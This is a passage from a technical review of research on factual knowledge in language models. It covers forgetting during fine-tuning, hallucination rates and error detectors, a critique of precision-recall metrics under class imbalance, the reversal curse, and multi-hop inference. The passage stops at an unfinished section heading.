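Zucchet and colleagues took a model that had learned facts about 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on 1,000 to 16,000 new ones. Within a few hundred steps, it forgot much of what it had learned about the original people, while learning very little about the new ones. It forgot more when there were more new people. It learned the new facts with further training.

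The model began giving confident wrong answers about people it had never seen as soon as it began to learn about individuals. Its loss on unseen people was therefore worse than the baseline when fine-tuning started, and fine-tuning first had to undo that confidence.

Replay, which mixes biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning text, helped the model recover old facts but didn't prevent the initial drop. Zucchet and colleagues tried mixtures with roughly 33% to 97% old biographies. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified one-layer model mathematically in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. Their analysis favours replay over regularisation, which penalises changes to the weights, because regularisation changes only how fast the model forgets, whereas replay changes the state it converges to. They report the same pattern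 in larger models trained on biographies, where even a small share of replay preserved much of the old knowledge.

The damage seems to be in the feed-forward layers. Attention hardly changed during fine-tuning, so the model was still attending to the right words. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the collapse in a tiny network without attention by teaching it 8,192 arbitrary pairs and then training it on new ones.

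Another experiment by Zucchet and colleagues showed that the sudden loss of old facts came from fine-tuning on people who were entirely new to the model, not from fine-tuning itself. They trained a model on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. It learned the frequent people well but got only about half of the attributes of the other 120,000 right. Fine-tuning on those rarer people raised accuracy on them to nearly 70% without the sudden loss. A researcher can't tell new people from badly learned ones by the model's answers alone, because it gets facts wrong about both groups. Zucchet and colleagues could tell them apart because they had a list of everyone in the training text.

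## Errors about facts that were in the training text

Even a model that has trained on a fact many times can get it wrong. Hron and colleagues measured how the rate of these errors depends on model size, training length and the number of facts. They trained Transformers from random weights on 1%, 10% or all of Google's Knowledge Graph. The models came in five sizes, with 3.15 million, 25.2 million, 113 million, 403 million and 1.61 billion parameters (not counting the tables that convert tokens into numbers). The researchers checked answers against the training corpus, so a wrong answer to a training question meant that the model had failed to store or retrieve the fact.

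### How many errors remain

For a given set of facts, larger models and longer training generally led to fewer hallucinations. After 200 passes over the 1% set, the largest model still gave wrong answers about 5% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the rate fell to about 1.5%, but the model named fewer of the correct objects when a question had several.

An error rate of 5% at temperature 1 means that the model gave wrong objects an average of 5% of the probability, whereas 1.5% at temperature 0 is roughly the share of questions on which its top answer is wrong. Those questions can account for at most 1.5 of the 5 percentage points. At least 70% of the wrong answers at temperature 1 were therefore on questions that the model gets right at temperature 0.

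The largest model's remaining errors probably aren't due to a lack of capacity. If it could store 1 to 2 bits per parameter, as in the experiments with invented biographies, it could store about 250 to 500 bits for each of the 6.5 million triples in the 1% set. Few names or titles contain that much information. By the same estimate, the smallest model could store at most 1 bit per triple, so it could not have memorised them all. Hron and colleagues don't break down the largest model's errors by relation or by number of correct answers, so the cause of those errors is still unknown.

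A model needed about 20 passes over its training text to come close to the lowest error rate for its size. Developers usually train ordinary language models for only one or a few passes, but a fact may appear in many places in that text, whereas each triple appeared only once per pass. Training loss was an imperfect guide to progress. On the 1% set, the error rates of the 113-million- and 403-million-parameter models rose at some point without a matching rise in the loss.

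After the same number of passes, a model of the same size hallucinated more often when trained on the 10% set than on the 1% set, and its training loss was higher. With web text, more data normally lowers the loss. Hron and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a model can't infer most of these facts from others and the corpus doesn't repeat them, so each added triple is one more thing to memorise. They suspect that web text behaves differently because it contains so much repetition.

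Training made only one or two passes over the full graph, while the smaller sets needed 20. Twenty passes over the full graph would have taken 5.2 million training steps, ten times as many as the longest run. Even then, the largest model would have had room for only about 6 bits per triple.

### What long training does to guesses

Hron and colleagues also asked the models about subjects left out of training. Every model hallucinated on at least 50% of these questions, which is unsurprising because facts such as an album's tracks or a person's date of birth can't be worked out without having seen them. The error rate on unseen facts eventually rose with more training passes, and it rose more steeply at temperature 0. The 20 or more passes that a model needed to recall its training facts could therefore make it worse at guessing unseen ones.

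Zucchet and colleagues observed that models are overconfident about unseen people, which suggests why. After memorising many individuals, a model might give an unseen person the birthplace of someone with a similar name instead of a common birthplace, which would usually be a better guess. The model is still less confident about unseen people than about seen ones, so its confidence can help show which answers to trust.

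Successful guesses also affect the 5% figure. If the largest model could guess half of the facts it hadn't memorised, correcting for guessing lowers its recall from 95% to about 90%. After 200 passes, it probably guessed unseen facts correctly less than half the time, which would put its recall between 90% and 95%.

### Ten times larger than optimal?

With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated which combination gives the lowest loss. People often summarise their result as about 20 tokens per parameter. Hron and colleagues report that their best models were ten times larger than Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for the number of training tokens. They conclude that reducing hallucinations on training facts to 5% takes about ten times the computing that developers consider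 optimal.

They don't show the calculation, and the answer depends on how one counts repeated text. About 20 triples fit into each 256-token sequence, so one pass over the 1% set is about 83 million tokens. For the model with 1.61 billion parameters, the rule of thumb gives:

| Passes counted | Tokens | Recommended parameters | How many times larger the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 million | 4 million | 390 |
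| 20 | 1.7 billion | 83 million | 19 |
| 100 | 8.3 billion | 416 million | 4 |
| 200 | 16.7 billion | 833 million | 2 |

"Ten times larger" roughly fits a run of 20 passes, but the run that reached 5% had 200. If every pass counts in full, that run's model was only about twice the recommended size. However, a model surely learns less from the 200th reading of a triple than from the first, and the sizing rule was made for text that a model reads about once. The rule also minimises the average loss over all tokens, not the number of wrong facts. The factor of ten is therefore less certain than the conclusion that near-complete recall took both a large model and a great deal of repetition.

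### Training detectors to catch the errors

Since removing the errors took so much compute, Hron and colleagues tried to detect them. They trained separate detectors for each language model on the answers that model gave at temperature 1.

Some detectors read the subject, the relation and the model's complete object before judging whether the object was wrong. Others judged one token at a time from the model's internal representation of it, and had to find the first wrong token. For example, if the correct answer is "Porto" and the model writes "Porvoo" as "Por" and "voo", the detector should flag only "voo", because "Por" could still lead to the right answer. Hron and colleagues also tried having detectors predict errors before the model started its answer, but this was less accurate in preliminary tests.

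For both tasks, Hron and colleagues built two detectors. One added a new output layer to the language model and trained only that layer. The other started as a copy of the language model and retrained all its weights, which takes more compute. A fully retrained detector doesn't have to remain a useful language model, so they treat its performance as a rough upper limit on what a model could achieve by learning to say "I don't know" or to criticise its own answers. The limit is rough because they couldn't tune the settings for each of more than 300 possible combinations of model, task and method.

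Full retraining worked better than a new output layer. The low-compute token detectors performed worst when attached near the model's input, better at later layers, and often somewhat worse again near the output. The main results for these detectors use the top layer, so they are typically a few percent below the best the method could do.

Accuracy, the share of answers that a detector judged correctly, was high and tended to rise with the size of the language model. But when 5% of the answers are wrong, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate. Hron and colleagues therefore used precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. A stricter threshold for flagging answers usually raises precision and lowers recall. The precision-recall curve plots one against the other at every threshold, and the area under it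 summarises the detector's performance in a single number.

By this measure, detectors that judged whole answers did better than those that judged tokens, the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. The area was smaller for language models that hallucinated less. The largest models had the lowest curves and the smallest models the highest. Hron and colleagues conclude that larger, longer-trained models make fewer errors, but that the remaining errors are harder to detect.

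### The error rate changes the precision

That conclusion relies on a statement in the paper that the area under the precision-recall curve doesn't depend on how often the language model hallucinates. This is incorrect. If a share e of the answers is wrong, and a detector flags a share h of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, then

precision = e × h / (e × h + (1 − e) × f)

In *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, Williams (2020) derives an equivalent formula for classifiers in general. Its application to these detectors is this report's own argument, not one taken from a published reply to Hron and colleagues.

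Take a detector that always flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. For every 10,000 answers, it produces:

| Wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1.5% | 135 | 493 | 21% |

The detector distinguishes correct answers from errors equally well in every row. Its precision falls because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to flag by mistake.

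The same thing happens at every threshold, so the whole curve drops. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) notes that the curve always ends at the share of positive cases, which here are the wrong answers. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) keep a classifier's score distributions fixed and reduce the share of positive cases from 50% to 5%. Precision drops from 94.4% to 47.2%, and average precision, a standard estimate of the area under the curve, drops from 0.918 to 0.463.

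The ROC curve avoids this problem because it plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged, and neither share depends on how common errors are. The area under the curve is the probability that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a random right one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, report both ROC and precision-recall areas for models that answer questions about medical images, and the two measures can support different conclusions. With the best detector, the ROC area was 79.9% for LLaVA-v1.6 and 91.4% for Lingshu, so Lingshu's errors were easier to detect. But LLaVA-v1.6 had the higher precision-recall area, 92.2% compared with 88.9%, because it was wrong 74% of the time and Lingshu only 44%. Another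 detector did worse than chance on a third model, with an ROC area of 37%. Its precision-recall area was still 73%, since more than three quarters of that model's answers were wrong.

### What remains of the claim

Precision-recall curves should fall as models make fewer errors, even if the detectors are equally good, so the falling curves don't show that larger models' errors are harder to recognise. Hron and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the imbalance between right and wrong answers strongly affected the detectors, and that they used the precision-recall curve to deal with it, but that curve doesn't remove the effect.

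The claim is still true in practice for someone who uses a detector, because if a model is rarely wrong, a larger share of the warnings will be false alarms unless the detector improves. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) says that whether a measure should depend on the share of positive cases varies with the context, but that this dependence is undesirable for comparing models in general.

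The stronger claim about the errors themselves could also be true, because a larger model may first stop making the errors that are easiest to recognise, leaving only those where it is confidently wrong. But most of the largest model's errors at temperature 1 were on questions it gets right at temperature 0, and it would often have given the wrong object a low probability. Such errors should be relatively easy to catch, except on questions with many correct objects, where each correct object has a low probability too. The larger models also had larger detectors, because the detectors started as copies of them.

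Hron and colleagues' own data could settle much of this. Rearranging the formula gives the share of right answers that a detector flagged, where p is its precision:

f = h × e / (1 − e) × (1 − p) / p

Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of errors. One has a precision of 95% on a model that is wrong half the time, and the other has a precision of 60% on a model that is wrong 5% of the time. The first flags 4.7% of right answers and the second only 3.2%, so the second is better at separating wrong answers from right ones despite its lower precision. Applying this calculation at each point on the published curves would turn them into ROC curves.

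A researcher repeating the experiment could compare ROC areas, or the share of errors that each detector catches while flagging, say, 1% of right answers. They could also calculate every precision at the same error rate. Williams also discusses a measure called precision gain, which equals 1 − f/h and is therefore the same at any error rate. For the detector in the table, it is 94% in every row.

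Williams explains that imbalance in the detectors' training data should in principle only shift a classifier's threshold, leaving the curves unchanged. A detector can still learn less if it sees too few errors, but these detectors probably saw enough. No question in the 1% set had more than 20 correct objects, so there were at least 325,000 questions. With five answers to each and an error rate of 5%, the training data would have included at least 70,000 wrong answers.

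### Later work on detection

Studies using ROC areas don't agree on whether larger models' errors are harder to detect. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, asked seven models 500 trivia questions and tried two kinds of detector. One used the model's confidence, based on the probability it gave to its own answer. The other was a probe that read the model's internal activations. Four of the models belong to the Pythia family, whose members trained on the same collection of text:

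| Parameters | Wrong answers | ROC area, confidence | ROC area, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 90% | 0.575 | 0.583 |
| 410 million | 79% | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| 1.4 billion | 67% | 0.749 | 0.726 |
| 6.9 billion | 56% | 0.761 | 0.660 |

Errors became easier to detect from confidence as the models grew, while the probe improved up to 1.4 billion parameters and then got worse. Precision-recall areas would probably have suggested the opposite trend for confidence, since a random detector would have scored about 0.90 on the smallest model and 0.56 on the largest. The smallest model gave only 48 right answers, so its figures are imprecise, but that imprecision alone does not explain the gap of 0.19 between it and the largest.

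Studies comparing two model sizes disagree on whether a larger model's errors are easier to detect. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports an ROC area of 0.820 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and 0.897 for the 14-billion one, on a set of science questions. In *HalluScan* (2026), the average over several detection methods was 0.582 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 0.503 for the 3-billion one, but both are close to chance. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) kept the error rate fixed by having 17 models score the same biographies, and the size of the scoring model made little difference. Because ChatGPT wrote all the biographies, the study doesn't test whether larger models' own errors are easier to detect.

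All these models trained on natural text, so their errors mix facts they never saw with facts they failed to retain. Knowing more about the training text may not help a hallucination detector much by itself. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that the frequency of a question's words in the training data only weakly predicted hallucination, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.6 on general questions. The probabilities the model gave to its own answers were better predictors. However, word counts don't show whether the training text stated the fact needed to answer the question.

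Later controlled studies have examined other kinds of error. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) controlled every fact but put the facts in the prompt. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on models trained on invented biographies, but focused on people who weren't in the training text. They made surnames predict other attributes, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. With probability ρ, a person's attribute followed from their surname, and otherwise it was random.

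Some detectors worked well when the correlation strength ρ was 0. As ρ rose towards 0.9, the area under the ROC curve fell sharply for detectors based on confidence, attention or internal activations. The same happened when Wang, Dong and colleagues continued training an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model on the biographies. They also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. With stronger correlations, these models refused less often and recalled fewer facts about the people they did know. Models with 1 billion parameters were no more robust than those with 100 million.

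Some of the missing refusals may have been reasonable. At ρ = 0.9, a model that guesses from the surname will be right about strangers' attributes at least 90% of the time, provided the strangers' biographies follow the same pattern. The roughly 10% of people who don't fit the pattern are more worrying, because the model has as much reason to be confident about them as about everyone else. Real graphs contain similar patterns between names and places. If larger models learn these patterns better, some of their errors could be harder to detect even by ROC area, including errors about exceptions that were in the training text. A researcher could test this by varying ρ and model size together and asking only about people whose biographies the model had trained on.

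## Symmetry, inversion and reversed questions

A training text also implies facts that it never states. If Ben is the father of Eli, then Eli is the son of Ben, and anyone who knows what "father" and "son" mean can work out the second fact from the first. A researcher can leave one direction of some links out of the training text and then ask the model for it, to test whether the model has learned what the two words mean or has only memorised sentences.

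In 2020, Kassner and colleagues ran this test on BERT for five rules that infer a fact from a single other fact. They used a separate corpus for each rule. In the definitions below, e and f are entities, r and s are relations, and a and b are attributes:

| Rule | Definition | Example | Precision on withheld facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | (e, r, a) ⟺ (e, s, a) | Birds can fly, so birds are able to fly. | 98.3% |
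| Symmetry | (e, r, f) ⟺ (f, r, e) | Ben is married to Dina, so Dina is married to Ben. | 98.4% |
| Inversion | (e, r, f) ⟺ (f, s, e) | Ben is the father of Eli, so Eli is the son of Ben. | 87.2% |
| Implication | (e, r, a) ⟹ (e, s, b) | A dog is a mammal, so a dog has hair. | 80.5% |
| Negation | (e, r, a) ⟺ (e, not r, b), where a and b are opposites | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small. | 20.5% |

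BERT recalled more than 99.9% of the training facts for every rule, so the differences come from inference. Negation was hard partly because the model had so many pairs of opposites to learn. When Kassner and colleagues cut the number of attributes from 1,000 to 125, precision rose to 91%. Even so, the model hadn't learned what "not" means in general. For attributes without an opposite, it completed both "is" and "is not" with the same word in 38% of cases.

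### A rule applied to every relation

The high scores for symmetry and inversion were misleading too. Only half of the relations in the symmetry corpus were symmetric, and the rest appeared in random facts. When Kassner and colleagues tested reversals of those random facts, the model predicted them nearly 100% of the time, as if "Ben is the father of Eli" implied "Eli is the father of Ben".

They considered this test unfair because nothing in the corpus showed that a relation could be non-symmetric. They therefore added clearly non-symmetric relations, with pairs of facts such as "Ben is the father of Eli" and "Eli is the father of Hugo". The model memorised these facts but treated only 14.9% of the withheld facts as non-symmetric.

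The inversion model made similar mistakes. It might infer from "Ben is the father of Eli" that Eli is the son of Ben, but also that Ben is the son of Eli. After Kassner and colleagues added counter-evidence, precision on withheld facts fell from 87% to 17%. That drop may overstate the failure, because the added facts gave each withheld question a second correct answer, which the model had memorised. If that answer stayed in the ranking, even a model that ranked the inferred answer second would have been marked wrong.

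Still, the model had mostly learned that two entities belong together and that their order doesn't matter. Pretrained models make a related error with natural text. BERT and RoBERTa often gave the same word as both an opposite and a synonym of "high".

### Known people and new people

Zhu and colleagues studied the same two rules in GPT-2-style models, which read and write from left to right. Their inverse pairs were father and son, husband and wife, and uncle and niece, and their symmetric relations were friend, brother and spouse. They gave each model three tests, the first two about people in the 500 evaluation graphs, which state only one direction of each link:

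- **Memory:** facts in the evaluation text, such as "Who is the father of Eli?" after "Ben is the father of Eli".
- **Inference about known people:** the withheld direction, such as "Who is the son of Ben?".
- **Inference about new people:** a prompt that gives one direction of a link between unfamiliar people (though some of their names may be reused) and asks for the other.

With 2,000 training graphs, a 12-layer model correctly answered more than 95% of questions about withheld facts for known people, but almost none for new people. Training on more graphs reversed this pattern. Before fine-tuning, accuracy at completing sentences about new people's inverse relations rose to 18% with 5,000 graphs and 95% with 10,000. After fine-tuning, accuracy on full questions about new people jumped only beyond 20,000 graphs, then reached about 85% and was still rising. Accuracy on withheld facts about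 known people fell below 5% at 200,000 graphs.

Varied wording mattered as well. With 10,000 graphs, Zhu and colleagues changed the number of differently worded paragraphs for each graph and tested sentence completion for new people:

| Paragraphs per graph | Inversion | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 30.2% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 66.6% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 97.0% |

Varied text couldn't make up for having too few graphs, though. With only 2,000 graphs, accuracy stayed at 0% even with 100 paragraphs for each. An already trained GPT-2 model also needed many examples. It completed 6% of the inverse sentences correctly before any extra training, 38% after training on 30,000 graphs and 99% after 50,000.

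Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned what the relations mean, but a model could pass both inference tests without knowing this. In the evaluation text, each person comes first in at most one sentence about a relationship. A model can therefore answer "Who is the son of Ben?" by naming the person who follows Ben in that sentence, without knowing what "son" means. The prompts about new people name only two people, so "Eli is the son of" can only end with Ben. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that models may solve some of these prompts by shallow matching. Two-layer models reached about 85% on new people but stayed near 0% on known ones, which fits that explanation. None of the tests included a relation that can't be reversed, the control that exposed the problem in BERT.

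Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy for known people to limited capacity, and deeper models did better. But 200,000 graphs contain about 14 million bits, by a count like the one used for the biographies. For a 12-layer model with about 85 million parameters, that is less than 0.2 bits per parameter, far below the 2 bits per parameter that similar models have stored. The model may have had enough capacity but failed to store the facts in a form it could use to answer questions.

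### Word order or missing knowledge

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the failure of models trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they built a dataset of fictitious celebrities by randomly pairing names and descriptions written by GPT-4, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A model fine-tuned on such sentences and then given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

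One possible explanation is that the model has not learned that one relation is the inverse of the other. Another is that it has learned this but cannot retrieve the first name from the second, because left-to-right training on "Ben is the father of Eli" teaches it to predict Eli after Ben but never Ben after Eli.

Zhu and colleagues separated the two by changing the order of the names without changing the relation. "Ben is the father of whom?" keeps the order of the training sentence, and "Who is the father of Eli?" reverses it. Both use the word "father", so neither requires the model to know anything about "son". Accuracy was still far lower on the reversed questions. For jobs, where the training text used both orders ("chef is the job of Ben" and "Ben works as a chef"), the gap almost disappeared.

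They also found that performance was about the same on symmetric and inverse relations when the order of names was the same. They argue that a model with a poor grasp of inversion should have done worse on inverse relations. This is weaker evidence, because a model that ignored the relation word would also do equally well on both. The comparison within "father" is enough to show that word order alone can cause a failure.

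It may also explain why the best accuracy on remembered relationships was around 50%, while accuracy on jobs reached 95%, because the relationship questions were reversed. Each paragraph is about three people and its sentences are in random order, so the model gets some training in predicting the other two names after Eli's. A model that had learned which three people belong together, but not how they are related, would be right half the time by guessing between the other two names.

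Allen-Zhu and Li had found a more complete failure in Part 3.2 of their series, also from 2023. They trained models on the invented biographies, which begin with the person's name, and asked who had a given birth date, birthplace, university and so on. Accuracy was close to zero even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. It didn't help to use larger models, reword and reorder the biographies, or mix reversed questions about half of the people into the original training. The models succeeded only when the biographies gave some attributes before the name. In the name-first biographies, unlike the paragraphs of Zhu and colleagues, the model never has to predict a name it hasn't already seen in the same text.

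Both studies attribute the problem to left-to-right training, and one remedy is to train in the other direction as well. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every training string twice, once forwards and once in reverse, with chosen parts such as names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

### Training with context on both sides

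Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that a bidirectional model such as BERT would solve the problem with reversed questions, because BERT does poorly even on forward questions about the biographies. When it has to fill in "Meta" before "Platforms", it can infer the missing word from "Platforms" without learning anything about the employee. Later experiments contradict their prediction.

Zhu and colleagues' gap-filling model is a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in blanks over several steps. Its accuracy on remembered relationships was only about 4% higher on reversed questions than on questions in the original order. They hadn't fully worked out how to fine-tune such a model, so they conclude only that the gap was small and don't compare its overall accuracy with GPT-2's.

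Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated which part of bidirectional training makes the difference. They used two methods. One was BERT-style filling of blanks. The other trained a left-to-right model to write out a sentence after reading a copy with some words masked. Ordinary left-to-right training scored near 0% on the reversed questions, even though most other facts appeared in both directions. In the last column, the researchers never masked the name that comes first in the forward sentence:

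| Dataset | Filling blanks | Left-to-right with masked copies | Either method, first name never masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

So the model could answer "Who is the father of Eli?" only if training had sometimes made it predict Ben with Eli in its context. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the model's internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and that a simple classifier couldn't reliably distinguish such pairs from certain pairs of different facts. They conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries, although their classifier could only detect a linear connection.

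Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, ask why practice with a blank before Eli should help with a blank after Eli. In the one-layer model they analyse, the score for Ben at a blank is a sum over the words in view:

score(Ben) = Σ_k α_k × Y(Ben, w_k)

Here α_k is the attention weight from the blank to word k, and Y(Ben, w_k) is how strongly that word supports the answer Ben. In most current models, position affects the attention but not Y. Training on "___ is the father of Eli" raises Y(Ben, Eli), and the model uses the same number to fill the blank in "Eli is the son of ___". Jeon and colleagues prove that, if only the change in Y is counted, a small training step on the first sentence also reduces the error on the second.

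They tested this on strings containing one pair of letters and some filler, always with the letters in the same order. A one-layer diffusion model correctly completed 34% to 56% of the reversed strings, compared with 0% for a left-to-right model. When they made position affect Y as well, accuracy on strings of ten characters fell from 43% to 12%. When position only added a constant to the attention score, accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

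Jeon and colleagues describe shared storage and Coda-Forno and colleagues describe separate entries, but the two accounts are compatible. The two positions of the blank share storage, while each direction of recall has its own entry. Recalling Ben from Eli depends on Y(Ben, Eli), and recalling Eli from Ben depends on Y(Eli, Ben). If the model never has to predict the first name, Y(Ben, Eli) gets no training, which explains why accuracy drops to zero.

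The letter strings have no relation words, and nothing in training suggests that their order can be reversed. A model that scores nearly 100% on them is ignoring order, much as BERT did when it treated every relation as symmetric. Good performance on reversed questions is therefore weak evidence that a bidirectional model understands the relation. Jeon and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover how models learn inverse relations or when a model reverses facts it shouldn't.

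He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, argue that missing knowledge of relations does matter. They trained LLaDA, a finished diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on sentences of the form "A's parent is B" and fine-tuned it on the matching question. With Eli as A and Ben as B, its accuracy on four questions was:

| Question | Relation word | Order of names | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
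| Who is Eli's parent? | same | same | 92.0% |
| Whose child is Eli? | inverse | same | 24.5% |
| Whose parent is Ben? | same | reversed | 24.9% |
| Who is Ben's child? | inverse | reversed | 46.7% |

The second row seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, since accuracy still falls sharply even though the order is unchanged. But if the relation word and the order each caused a separate loss, the last question should have been the hardest. The model answered it more accurately than the two before it, probably because its wording is closest to the question used in fine-tuning. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on "A is whose child?" instead, accuracy on "Who is A's parent?" fell to 6%, although the training sentences stated that fact directly. Much of the loss may therefore come from unfamiliar questions. Another 27% of the errors He and colleagues examined involved names the model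 had pieced together wrongly, which is close to the weakness Allen-Zhu and Li saw in BERT.

### Left-to-right models that reverse facts

Some models trained left to right can answer reversed questions without having seen the reversed facts, so left-to-right training alone is not enough to cause the failure. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained ordinary left-to-right Transformers on six pairs of inverse relations, with both directions for one group of entities and only one direction for another. Each entity was a single symbol. On the withheld direction, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer was between 0.81 and 0.975, where 1 means that the right answer always came first.

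Wang and Sun then gave each entity a name made of two tokens, each shared with other entities. Accuracy fell to 0%, regardless of the model's depth. The order of the facts was the same in both experiments, so order can't be the whole explanation. Wang and Sun suggest that a model forms one representation of Ben when it reads his name and another when it is about to write the name, and that ordinary training doesn't connect the two. Models designed to predict an entity's representation instead of its name learned to reverse facts, which supports this account.

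Data and training settings can matter too. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised a finished 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% by changing only the fine-tuning data. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained left-to-right models from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people, leaving out the "father" and "mother" facts for half of them. The researchers trained three models at each of nine values of weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small. With weight decay below 1, every model did poorly on the withheld facts. At higher values, some models answered almost all of them correctly and others still failed, depending on the random seed.

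Kim and colleagues' task is easier than most because everyone in a family shares a middle and last name. The full name in "Who is Julian Scott Wall's mother?" identifies the family, which has only three mothers, so a random choice among them would be right a third of the time. The failing model that they analysed in detail scored below 40%, close to chance. The successful one scored above 98%, so it must have distinguished Julian's mother from the other two.

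## Inferring facts through several links

The question "Whom did Ada's son marry?" requires two facts from the family graph, (Ada, mother of, Ben) and (Ben, married to, Dina), but names neither Ben nor Dina. If a model first writes "Ada's son is Ben", the second step is easy because Ben's name is now in the text. Without that sentence, the model has to retrieve Ben from its weights and use him to retrieve Dina before it produces the first word of its answer. During this single pass, information in a Transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If the model stores Ben's marriage in layers below the one where it identifies Ada's son, it can't combine the two facts even though it has stored both.

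A correct answer to such a question from a model trained on web text is weak evidence that the model combined the two links. A page about Ada may mention her daughter-in-law, so the model could connect Ada to Dina without using Ben. A researcher who generates the corpus can confirm that it states both links and never mentions Ada and Dina together.

### A first test on BERT

In 2020, Kassner and colleagues included this kind of inference, which they call composition, among the rules they tested on BERT. They drew 20 sets of three relations and generated 800 chains for each set. Each chain had the form (e, r, f) and (f, s, g), with the conclusion (e, t, g). As with the other rules, BERT recalled almost all of the training facts, but its precision on the withheld 10% of conclusions was 0.01%, compared with about 0.02% for picking one of the 5,000 entities at random.

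Longer training didn't help. The design of the corpus may have contributed to the failure, because it made the test unusually hard. Every chain had its own randomly drawn entities, so the two links behind a withheld conclusion almost never supported any other conclusion. BERT had to combine facts that had only appeared separately. The corpus also contained few examples of the inference, with fewer than one conclusion for every two links.

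Kassner and colleagues then put the entities into groups of ten and linked whole groups. For example, every plane is faster than every car, and every car is faster than every bike, so every plane is faster than every bike. They also stated in the text which entities belonged to the same group. Precision on withheld conclusions now peaked at 76%, and they concluded that BERT can learn two-hop rules when the facts have a rich enough structure.

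However, the grouped corpus made the missing conclusions easier to infer, because about 90 of the 100 conclusions that connect two groups were in the training text. A model that had read that a plane is faster than nine of the ten bikes could infer the tenth from the group alone, without using the cars. The 76% therefore shows that BERT could generalise within groups, but it may not have joined any links.

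### Late generalisation

Wang, Yue and colleagues gave a model much more practice. They trained an eight-layer Transformer on their random graph of 2,000 entities, with all the atomic facts and many of the two-hop facts that follow from them. They described the amount of practice by a ratio:

φ = (deduced facts in the training text) / (atomic facts used to deduce them)

At φ = 7.2, the model fitted its training text after about 14,000 steps. Its accuracy on unseen combinations had not exceeded 9.2% by then. Wang, Yue and colleagues kept training, and accuracy approached 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers call it grokking when a model generalises long after it has memorised its training data.

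The jump came sooner when the ratio was higher. At φ = 18, the model got 96.7% of the unseen combinations right before it had finished fitting the training text. The graph allows a ratio of about 19, so that text included roughly 95% of the possible combinations. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed did not change how many passes over the text the model needed to generalise after memorising it.

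Wang, Yue and colleagues explain the delay by counting what a model has to store. At φ = 7.2, a model that memorises everything needs 40,000 atomic facts and 273,600 deduced ones. A model that joins facts stores the atomic facts in its lower layers and, in its upper layers, a second copy of those that serve as the second link. This takes at most 78,000 entries in total. Memorising is quicker to learn, but joining takes about a quarter of the storage, so weight decay slowly favours it. As expected from this explanation, stronger weight decay made the jump happen earlier.

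They also replaced the model's internal state at the first relation with the state from a different question. Early in training, this hardly changed the final answer, so the model wasn't using the middle entity. The replacement had a much larger effect as the model began to generalise. By the end of training, the lower layers were retrieving the middle entity and the upper layers were using it to find the answer.

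The researchers had kept 5% of the atomic facts out of every combination in training. On questions that joined two of these facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps. The second copy also explains this failure, because nothing in training rewarded copying these facts into the model's upper layers.

The same model could use facts it hadn't practised using when it didn't have to look them up one after another. In another experiment, it trained on entities' attributes and on many comparisons between entities, for example by age. It could then compare entities correctly even when their attribute values had never appeared in a training comparison. The model can look up both values at the same time in the same layers, so it needs only one stored copy of each fact.

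### First link or second link

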